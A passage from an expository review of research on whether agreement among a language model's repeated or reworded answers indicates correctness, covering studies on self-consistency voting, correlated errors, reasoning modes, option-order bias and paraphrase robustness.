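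Kohli concludes that shared difficulty does not explain most of the dependence. It seems safer to conclude only that the pairs the models found hard were mostly not the ones that divided the human annotators. Eckhardt and Lee define difficulty as the share of solvers who fail, and by that definition those pairs were difficult for models. The nine models also ran at a temperature of zero, which leaves little or no random variation within a problem for them to share.

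Difficulty can also depend on what the correct answer is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines votes from 28 language models on four tasks and lets the correlation between the models' errors vary with the true state, such as whether a claim is true or false. Any positive correlation within a state leaves some error in even the largest committee. The correlation can also change how many votes a committee should require before accepting a claim, if wrongly accepting one is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Models that share a tendency to accept plausible falsehoods will agree on "true" for those falsehoods as well as for true claims, so their agreement on "true" deserves less confidence than their agreement on "false".

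## How often is a model wrong when its own samples agree?

The error rate varies widely with the model and the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the answers with the highest agreement were wrong about 20% of the time for one model and 71% of the time for another.

### An audit of 265,000 samples

The largest test of this kind is Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course, whom Ding calls runners, sampled models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question at a temperature of 1.0. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The runners wrote their own prompts, and two or three of them usually put the same question to the same model. The 265,000 samples form 5,300 entries, each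 made up of one runner's 50 samples from one model on one question.

For each entry, Ding compared the agreement rate with whether the most common answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two (0 means no association and 1 is the maximum) was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test, so agreement predicted correctness only weakly or moderately. For every model and prompt style, the correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA, as expected if wrong answers match less often on open-ended questions.

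The table gives the results on GPQA. The last column is approximate and follows from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Entries with an agreement rate of at least 0.8 | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason in steps | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

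GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement, but keeping only its high-agreement answers reduced its error rate the least. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when agreement was high. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter cut the error rate from 42% to 28%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement for every runner who tried them, whatever prompt they had written. Ding suggests that the training that follows a model's initial training on text may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but did not test this.

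The 48% figure has several weaknesses. The models are old, and no one recorded which versions were used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more often than GPT-4.1-mini's (0.89 against 0.82 on average), and both models had an accuracy of 48%, but the sample was too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement was also less informative. Some GPQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, and a model that always answers such a question correctly is counted as confidently wrong. Ding also found, by shuffling the answer options, that part of the agreement came from their position.

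Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on newer models. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, high-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, yet its majority answers were slightly less accurate than Sonnet's (58% against 63%). Ding could not control the temperature, and with 48 questions, a few different answers would change the ranking.

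Agreement was more useful for saving samples. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus forms, and it needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. This can work even if agreement is weak evidence of correctness, because when the early samples nearly all match, the remaining ones will almost certainly leave the winner unchanged, whether it is right or wrong. Using low agreement to decide which questions to pass to a more expensive model worked badly here. The best version reached 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1-mini on every question, because GPT-4.1 was no better at the questions passed to it.

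For some small models, high agreement means even less. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) grouped two such models' majority answers on GPQA Diamond by level of agreement. In the highest-agreement group, the Qwen model was right 52.5% of the time and the Llama model only 28.6%. Llama was less accurate there than in its own low-agreement group, so more agreement was a reason for less confidence, as in the earlier example of a problem set with traps. Voting was also less likely than a single sample to give the correct answer on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. This happens whenever the correct answer is not the model's most common one.

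### Newer models and other subjects

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested six recent language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 1,700 multiple-choice questions covering graduate-level knowledge and law examinations. Each model received every question eight times in identical form, at low reasoning effort. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same option all eight times on 82% of the questions, or about 1,394, and gave more than one answer on the other 306 or so. Its first answer was wrong on 485 questions. Even if all 306 questions with varying answers were among those 485, at least 179 of the unanimous answers were wrong, or 13%. The true share could be considerably higher.

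The same experiment included decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of generating text. Two versions of one such system, Jev, were right on only 54% to 55% of the questions for which all eight answers matched. An imitation of Jev gave the same option all eight times on all 1,700 questions and was wrong on 52% of them. Agreement therefore cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and eight requests provide no more information than one.

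Language models can come close to this extreme. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models predicted how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Using five runs instead of one did not detectably change its error for the group of voters it predicted worst.

Agreement looks much more reliable on easier questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance examinations and on calculations from financial tables. Most of the repeated questions differed in wording or format, so the test was stricter than resampling. Consistent answers were wrong 5.8% of the time, and the others 34% of the time. Keeping only the consistent answers therefore cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But because about 90% of answers were consistent,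 they still contained 60% of all the errors.

On medical questions, the error rate of unanimous answers depends strongly on difficulty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three standard test sets, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, the candidates agreed less often (on 29% of questions, compared with 55% to 59% on the others), but 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold such as "accept if all eight agree" will have the same error rate from one subject to another.

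### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which every sample gives the same wrong answer. They took a model's greedy answer to a factual question, sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error *self-consistent* if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing. They used another model to check meaning, and counted two answers as the same if each implied the other. Under this definition, many errors shared by a large majority of samples count as inconsistent. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 further samples would repeat it only about one time in five.

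The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking for disagreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of a large model's errors. This trend comes from short factual questions and older models, so it may not hold for long reasoning or current systems.

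Tan and colleagues then tested four ways of detecting errors. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the range of scores over four models and both question sets.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
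|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How far the meanings of ten samples differ | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | How probable the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it measures variation between samples and the samples of a self-consistent error do not vary. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, which makes them look more likely to be wrong than the errors do, so the score can fall below 0.5. Token probability has a similar weakness, because a model that repeats an answer 16 times usually gives it a high probability.

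The drop for the probe is more interesting because the probe does not use agreement. It uses the numbers inside the network as the model processes its answer. The researchers trained it separately on each kind of error with equal amounts of data, and it was still worse at telling self-consistent errors from correct answers. The model therefore contains some internal signal of these errors, but it is weaker than the signal for other errors.

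When Tan and colleagues ran the answer through a second model and combined a probe on that model's activations with the original probe, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose in all eight cases, by between 0.01 and 0.08. They had noticed that different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors. The larger Llama-3.1-70B, for example, consistently repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B.

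Independent samples can repeat a mistake because the model tends to give that answer. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this tendency is enough to explain the agreement behind wrong majorities. For each question in Ding's data, they set aside one run and used the others to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the result with the run they had set aside.

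The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. It reproduced essentially all of the agreement for five open models, which the researchers sampled themselves under one fixed procedure. The shortfall in Ding's GPT-4.1 data may be because the prompts differed between runs, which could change the favoured wrong answer. A simulation that let this preference vary between runs more than made up the shortfall. But the GPT-4.1 and open-model data were collected under different procedures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the models.

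A model can also consistently prefer a wrong answer when there are many possible answers. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) had models plan workflows, where each answer is a series of tool calls. On 25 tasks, a vote among Qwen3.5-9B's samples chose a wrong workflow, and a vote in a separate run chose the same workflow on 24 of them. Repeating the vote would have made these mistakes look more reliable.

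### What reasoning does to a model's errors

Unlike many newer models, GPT-4.1 was not trained to reason at length before answering. The two kinds of model are hard to compare because they usually also differ in training data and size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models with a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings the same.

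The experiment covered two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and four other models for comparison. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, and the Qwen3 models did so in each of their two modes, giving 74,944 samples in total. Three of the five test sets were mathematics with open answers, and the other two were multiple choice. Althoubi estimated the collision rate by taking every pair of wrong samples on a problem and calculating the share that matched.

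The collision rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, five for each model size. The table shows results for the larger model.

| Test set | Collision rate, reasoning off | Collision rate, reasoning on | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning off | Problems mostly wrong, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
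| AMC | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

With reasoning on, the model gets fewer problems wrong, and those that remain are harder. The wrong answers to harder problems might be more tempting, which would raise the collision rate even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that produced at least two wrong samples in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, but the other nine still showed a higher rate with reasoning on. The typical increase was 0.12, close to the 0.13 in the full comparison. The individual estimates are uncertain, especially for AMC, so the main evidence is that the rate rose in all nine comparisons.

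With reasoning, the model also gave fewer distinct answers to open questions. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 gave 522 without reasoning and 339 with it. On multiple-choice questions, where the options are fixed, more of the wrong samples fell on the same option. A fixed preference for, say, option C would not explain the change, since the weights and questions were the same with and without reasoning.

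When fewer than half the samples are right, the correct answer can win the vote only if the wrong answers are scattered, so a higher collision rate should make voting less effective on these problems. But reasoning also makes such problems rarer. On average, they made up 36.9% of the total with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On the remaining problems, the spread of the wrong answers hardly matters, because the correct answer already has about half the votes or more. Voting turned a mostly correct set of samples into a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of those problems.

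Voting does worse on each problem at risk, but far fewer problems are at risk, so the two effects roughly cancel. Raw accuracy gains don't show this. On MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the four models without reasoning and by 1.1 points for the four with it, which makes voting look a third as useful for the reasoning models. However, the models without reasoning had about 13.7 points left to gain and the reasoning models only 4.3, so both groups achieved about a quarter of their possible gain.

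This balance did not hold on the other four test sets, where the reasoning models captured 16% of the available gain and the other models 9%. The direct evidence that concentrated errors harm voting is also weak. On problems where some but fewer than half of the samples were right, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

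The odds multiplier for two agreeing paths, a/((1 − a)c), also shows the same trade-off. For the larger Qwen3 on GPQA, turning reasoning on raised the accuracy a from 0.57 to 0.69 and the collision rate c from 0.61 to 0.74. The multiplier rose from 2.2 to 3.0, but would have reached 3.7 if the collision rate had not changed. The calculation treats all questions as equally hard, so it only illustrates the direction of each effect.

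Reasoning models are right more often, but Althoubi found that agreement among their samples was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones across problems of varying difficulty. On MATH-500, the AUROC, which measures this separation, fell with reasoning from 0.95 to 0.92 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger. On the other test sets combined, it fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger.

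Guessing also limits what agreement can achieve on multiple-choice questions, since a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)g. Even a perfect detector could only rank the known answers above the wrong ones, and would be right half the time when comparing a lucky guess with a wrong answer. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

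maximum AUROC = K/a + (1 − K)g/(2a)

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, scored 38.6% on GPQA after Althoubi excluded answers that matched no option. With g = 0.25, this gives K = 0.18, so 53% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses and the maximum AUROC would be 0.735. The AUROC for its agreement was 0.605, which is poor, but it is 0.13 below that maximum, compared with 0.395 below a perfect score of 1.

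Giving some samples more weight did not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the length of the reasoning or the probability of the answer. Weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test set. It changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. When it did and one of the two answers was right, the weighted vote's answer was right only slightly more often than the plain vote's.

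When a model's majority answer is wrong, the correct answer is often missing from its other responses too. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models gave 16 responses to each of 150 questions. When the majority was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them would have failed in the other 57% of cases.

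### Repeated readings of one unfinished chain

Some systems check for agreement within a single chain of reasoning. They interrupt the model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop once several successive answers match, so the model doesn't have to generate the remaining steps.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, the study of answers that settle too early, also followed one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, through 1,500 chains on MATH-500. The researchers saved each complete chain, then went back and asked for an answer every 64 tokens, so the questions could not affect the reasoning. They recorded the first point at which three successive answers matched and contained no hesitant words such as "wait". The agreed answer was correct 50.5% of the time, while the final answers of the same chains were correct 90.7% of the time. In 736 of the chains, the answers agreed at some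 point on an answer the chain later abandoned, and 84.2% of those chains ended correctly. On one problem, the model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

To test whether an early answer was a settled belief, the researchers asked for it in two different wordings at the same point in the chain of reasoning. They did this at 46,360 points, using two models and three sets of mathematics problems. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Overall, both wordings were correct about equally often, so a faulty wording does not explain the disagreement. A model that had settled on a wrong answer early should have given it under either wording. It seems more likely that the request forced the model to produce an answer before it had one.

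Hand-labelling supported this explanation. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which successive answers agreed but were wrong. In 57% of them the model had not yet settled on an answer, and in another 19% the answer came from a formatting problem, such as giving a letter in reply to a question without options. Only 25% were wrong answers the model had settled on. These cases all came from one model with a short limit on its reasoning, which probably made unsettled answers more common.

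Requiring a longer run of matching answers before stopping makes it less likely that the chain would later have changed its answer, but it also saves fewer tokens. With a single reading, 60% of stops fixed an answer that the chain would later have changed. That share fell to 10.6% with twelve matching readings and stayed near 7% from 24 readings onwards, while the saving in tokens shrank from 92% to 8% at thirty readings. Of the 216 stops at twelve readings that fixed an answer the chain would have changed, 155 prevented a change from wrong to right and 16 prevented a change from right to wrong. None of the 3,520 versions of the rule tested met any of the three combinations of accuracy and savings set in advance. A method called DEER, which checks the model's confidence at natural breaks in the reasoning, met all three. Its most cautious version lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28%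 of the tokens.

Successive readings of one chain belong to the same path, because each contains nearly everything in the one before. Readings at tokens 640 and 704 share the first 640 tokens, including any misreading of the problem or slip in the arithmetic. Two paths that start from the same faulty rewrite will fail together for the same reason. Independently sampled chains would each have their own chance of making or avoiding the slip. Thirty matching readings of one chain therefore count as one vote, since they show only that one path has kept its answer for a while.

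The experiment did not separate two problems: the readings shared text, and the model was asked for some answers too early. That would require varying how much of the chain the readings share while keeping the stage of reasoning the same. The distinction matters in practice because waiting for the chain to finish removes the forced early answers but leaves any mistake that the chain never corrects.

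## Does agreement survive a change of wording or format?

Rewording or reformatting a question changes many of a model's individual answers, even when its overall accuracy barely moves. The effect is smaller in strong models that reason at length, but it persists. An answer that stays the same is more likely to be right than one that changes, although a model can give the same wrong answer under every wording.

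### What each kind of change tests

| Change | What stays the same | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The meaning of the question | The answer depends on particular words or sentence structures |
| Layout or prompt format | The question itself | The answer depends on details such as labels and spacing |
| Option order | The question and the set of options | The model prefers a position or letter, or has no clear favourite among the options |
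| Language | The problem | The model understands or reasons less well in one of the languages |
| Names | The numbers and the structure | The model relies on familiar details |
| Numbers | Usually the method, but not the answer | The model recalled an answer, or its method only worked for the original numbers |

Changing the numbers in a problem changes the correct answer, so it tests the model's method, not convergence stability as defined earlier. If the nine containers in the egg problem held 74 eggs instead of 66, the trays would hold 50 eggs instead of 30. A model that had memorised 30 would fail, but one that mistakenly counted trays would change its answer from 3 to 5, and the new numbers would not expose its misreading.

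Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the original method invalid. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) therefore labels each altered problem by whether the original method still works. If it does not, the label includes the wrong answer that method would give, so a tester can recognise when a model has used the familiar method without checking that it applies.

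*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a procedure that should still work when the problem's numbers change. On GSM8K problems, chains that had reached the correct answer also gave the right answer to the altered problem 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for chains that had gone wrong. But a check based on this idea rejected 45.5% of correct chains and 83.6% of wrong ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a chain is wrong by only 1.84.

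### Paraphrases and prompt formats

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's format could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A year later, Yue Zhou and colleagues showed that paraphrasing a maths problem could substantially change how well models solved it, and proposed taking a vote among the answers to different paraphrases. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) altered the numbers in school maths problems or added irrelevant clauses, and accuracy varied widely. Most such experiments reported accuracy over a whole test, which can hide changes in individual answers.

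Faghih and colleagues examined how 13 models answered individual questions, using greedy decoding. The table gives some of their results. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, each answer is graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

| Model and test | Change in accuracy from voting over wordings | Original result differs from the majority | Wordings give at least two different results |
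|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 points | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 points | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | −1.9 points | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 points | 23.1% | 39.2% |

The last row shows no change in accuracy because the model gained as many correct answers under rewording as it lost. Across six sizes of Qwen3, larger models and models with reasoning turned on were more consistent.

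Newer models still answer some tasks differently when the wording changes. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say whether a lesion in a medical scan was on the left, the right or both sides. Rephrasing the request changed 9% to 14% of their answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports changes in 8% to 23% of answers from four systems that read pathology slides, with no detectable change in accuracy. A hospital that checked only accuracy would not know that the same slide could receive different diagnoses.

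Random sampling could produce some of this variation even if the wording stayed the same. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) checked for this in systems that decide when to look up documents before answering. Accuracy varied much less across three runs at a temperature of 0.7 than it dropped when people rewrote the questions.

### How a preferred position creates agreement

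When the options in a multiple-choice question are reordered, a model can keep choosing the same letter even though it now stands for a different answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers asked it what type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. They rotated the options so that each one appeared in position A once, and the model answered A every time.

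The agreement rate is 1 if a program compares letters, but 0.25 if it compares the options behind them, since the model chose each of the four options once. When heat was not in position A, it still received probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and nearly all the rest went to whichever option was in position A. If we add up the probabilities over the four orders, heat has by far the highest total. The model favoured the correct answer, but its preference for position A was slightly stronger.

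Resampling can't reveal such a preference if the options stay in one order. For example, if "electrical" is always in position A, the model picks it with probability 0.56 in each sample. A vote over enough samples will then almost always return "electrical", and lowering the temperature will make the agreement look stronger.

Ding tested whether reordering the answer options changes which one wins the vote, using 48 GPQA questions with the correct answer in each position equally often. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The same option won in all three orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1-mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1 after shuffling. With so few questions, even GPT-4.1-mini's larger drop is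 uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling and 0.19 to 0.41 after.

Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, instead of the expected 25%. This is clear evidence of a position preference, but the effect seems too small to explain all the instability. When a model rates two options as almost equally plausible, a small disturbance can change its choice even without a fixed preference. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) separates these two causes in an analysis of 41 models. The frequency of answer changes varied with a model's accuracy and uncertainty, while the unevenness of its letter choices varied with its preference for particular option labels.

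Strong models are much less sensitive to option order on questions that are easy for them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the results of leading models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and those of small models on 25% to 30%. The changes went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, which the paper attributes to random variation. This is weak evidence, since a model that always preferred A would also gain and lose about equally if the correct answers were evenly spread across the letters. The models also showed no significant preference for any letter, which is better evidence.

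A method can also remove order sensitivity without making a model more reliable. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested a method in which the model first answers without seeing the options, and a program then picks the option closest in meaning. The order can't affect the result, so shuffling the options never changed the answers, but accuracy fell significantly.

### One problem in several languages

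Lai and colleagues used 250 GSM8K problems translated by humans into ten other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Of the three changes they tested, changing the language reduced agreement the most, followed by paraphrasing. Reordering the worked examples reduced it least, and every model's agreement rate stayed above 0.9 under that change.

Much of the disagreement came from weak language skills. Phi-3-7B solved 89.2% of the problems in English but only 5.2% in Telugu, and was below 20% in four of the eleven languages. Yet a vote over all eleven was right 91.2% of the time. Wrong answers to open numerical questions tend to differ from one another, so a language in which the model is usually wrong may add few votes to any one wrong answer. Voting raised accuracy from 93.2% in English to 95.6% for Qwen-2.5-72B, whose accuracy varied less across languages, but lowered it from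 80.8% to 78.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These gains come from comparing eleven attempts with one, so they combine the benefit of changing the language with the benefit of voting. A fair comparison would set the multilingual vote against a vote over eleven samples in English. Agreement across languages is also easier to interpret than disagreement, because a wrong answer in Telugu may reflect the model's weakness in Telugu more than its weakness in mathematics.

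### Does rewording separate the errors?

If changing the wording changes the answer, it might seem that paths with different wordings would make more independent errors. Whether they do depends on how far the wording changes the difficulty of a problem. As with the shared rewrites discussed earlier, two paths can fail together more often if they share one randomly chosen wording than if each has its own. If θ is the probability that a path fails on a given problem under a given wording, the difference is

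P(both fail, shared wording) − P(both fail, separate wordings) = average variance of θ across the wordings of a problem

If every wording misleads the model, both paths always fail, and rewording gains nothing. Rewording can also change answers often while adding almost no independence, because θ may hardly move. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.48 under one wording and 0.52 under another. A model that always gives the more probable answer will change its answer between the two wordings. But the variance of θ is only 0.0004, so if the paths are sampled instead, using separate wordings reduces joint failures by only 0.04 percentage points.

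*Beyond Consensus* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) describes Self-Consistent Mixture of Agents, a system that gives one model several versions of a problem, worded differently but with the same meaning. The rewordings varied the reasoning but left the error correlations unchanged, so they did not raise the limit on what majority voting could achieve.

The system also improved on voting by having another model read every chain of reasoning in full and compose an answer from them, even when all the chains agreed. This model corrected more answers than it spoiled, partly by using correct steps from chains that a vote would have discarded. According to *Beyond Consensus*, one model with reworded inputs did better than groups of different models on science questions, competition mathematics and programming. The rewordings helped because they produced different intermediate steps, which a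 count of final answers leaves out.

Giving the model a different role in the prompt also seems to add little independence. *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) measured error correlations between copies of Qwen-2.5-32B working on medical cases. The correlation was 0.690 when the copies had the same role and 0.648 when they had different roles. This difference raises 1/ρ, the limit on the effective number of paths, only from 1.45 to 1.54, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

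The results for charts were more encouraging. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had a program draw the same data in eight styles, which guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. For three models that read images, a vote over the eight drawings was 4.8 to 6.3 points more accurate than a vote over eight samples from one drawing. Agreement across drawings also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 higher. Most of the errors involved misreading something in the chart, and a new drawing can make a misread value easier to see, whereas paraphrasing a hard physics question doesn't make the physics easier.

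The kind of change also mattered more than the number of changes. After allowing for background variation, switching the software that drew the chart changed answers more than twice as often as the next most important factor. Most of the other style changes, including several that a person would easily notice, had no detectable effect.

### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task where the correct answer is certain. A prompt describes a queue of between 4 and 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. A second version turns some statements round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. GPT-5-mini was right 70% of the time on the original version and 72% on the second, which suggests stable performance.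 Following the 1,800 pairs individually gives a different picture:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both versions | 54.6% | 12.6% |
| Different answers | 15.4% | 17.4% |

Stability is useful evidence that an answer is right. Of the answers that stayed the same, 81% were right, compared with 47% of the original answers that changed. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found the same tendency for questions about images. They also used the stability of small open models' answers to predict which questions much larger models would get right, so stability must partly reflect how easy a question is.

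A test with one wording counts the 15.4% in the table as successes, although the model would have answered wrongly if a user had phrased the question the other way. Trying the other version would have given a warning about the 17.4% that were wrong and unstable, but not about the 12.6% that were wrong and stable.

Some of the changed answers may be due to random sampling, which Jiang and Zhai left at each provider's default setting. But phrasing evidently had an effect too. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, shuffling the statements alone changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while also reversing the phrasing of every statement lowered it by a further 9 to 11 points.

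Reasoning nearly eliminated mismatched answers for queues of up to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 gave matching answers to 79.2% of pairs with reasoning off and 99.4% with high reasoning effort. A separate test with 2,048 people, which also changed how the problems were presented, was much harder. The last three columns below are calculated from the accuracy and agreement that Jiang and Zhai report.

| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | Answers match | Both right | Both wrong | Matching answer is right |
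|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.5% | 13.0% | 79% |
| Low | 82.5% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 61% |
| Medium | 68.5% | 57.5% | 11.0% | 84% |
| High | 67.0% | 63.0% | 4.0% | 94% |

Agreement was highest at low effort, but it was also least reliable there. The researchers' correction for chance implies that about nine in ten answers at that setting were the same word. A model that answers "yes" nearly every time, or "no" nearly every time, will give consistent answers under any rewording, just as Phi-3-mini always answered A.

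### What stability leaves open

If two versions of a question have the same correct answer and a model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. Nobody needs an answer key to know this. For pairs of yes-or-no answers, the average error rate is

error rate = (share of pairs with different answers)/2 + (share of pairs that are both wrong)

A tester can measure the first term without knowing any correct answers. For GPT-5-mini, it shows that the error rate is at least 16.4%. The true rate was 29%, and the remaining 12.6% came from pairs with the same wrong answer. More generally, an agreement rate of 0.75 across equivalent wordings means that at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, but even an agreement rate of 1 doesn't show how many are right.

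An intervention can increase agreement while reducing accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai switched off selected components of a small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of matching answers rose from 81% to 93%, but accuracy fell on both versions. The figures imply that the share of pairs with two right answers stayed at about 52% while the share with two wrong answers rose from about 28% to 41%, so practically all the new agreement was on wrong answers.

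Training a model to agree with itself can have the same effect. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of their chart-reading models on its own majority answers. In all five runs, agreement rose on chart types left out of the training, and the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 10 to 27 points. They note that other researchers had reported gains from a similar method on photographs, so the outcome probably depends on how often the majority is right before training. If the majority is usually wrong about a type of problem, the training teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

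High agreement could guarantee that an answer is correct if wrong answers were always scattered. Khanbayov and Kurban show that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than a share s of the errors on a problem, an answer with an agreement rate above s must be correct. In their experiments, when the majority was wrong, its answer typically accounted for 67% to 75% of the errors, and for more in half of the cases. A shared misconception raises s to 1, so no agreement rate is high enough to guarantee a correct answer.

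Rewording a question can expose errors that depend on the wording, such as misreading a phrase or favoring one answer letter. If a model has learned a false fact or a faulty rule, every faithful paraphrase still calls for that fact or rule, and so does a translation if the model applies it in both languages. Exposing that kind of error requires a line of reasoning that reaches the answer without relying on the false fact or faulty rule.

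## Do different strategies in one model make different mistakes?

Two strategies can avoid each other's mistakes only in the steps they carry out differently. An algebraic solution and a code solution, for instance, both depend on how the model reads the problem. In problem-solving experiments, voting across answers from several strategies was little better than voting across answers from one. Mixing strategies had a clearer benefit when models checked proofs, where each prompt could direct the model to look for a different kind of error.

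### Checking algebra against code

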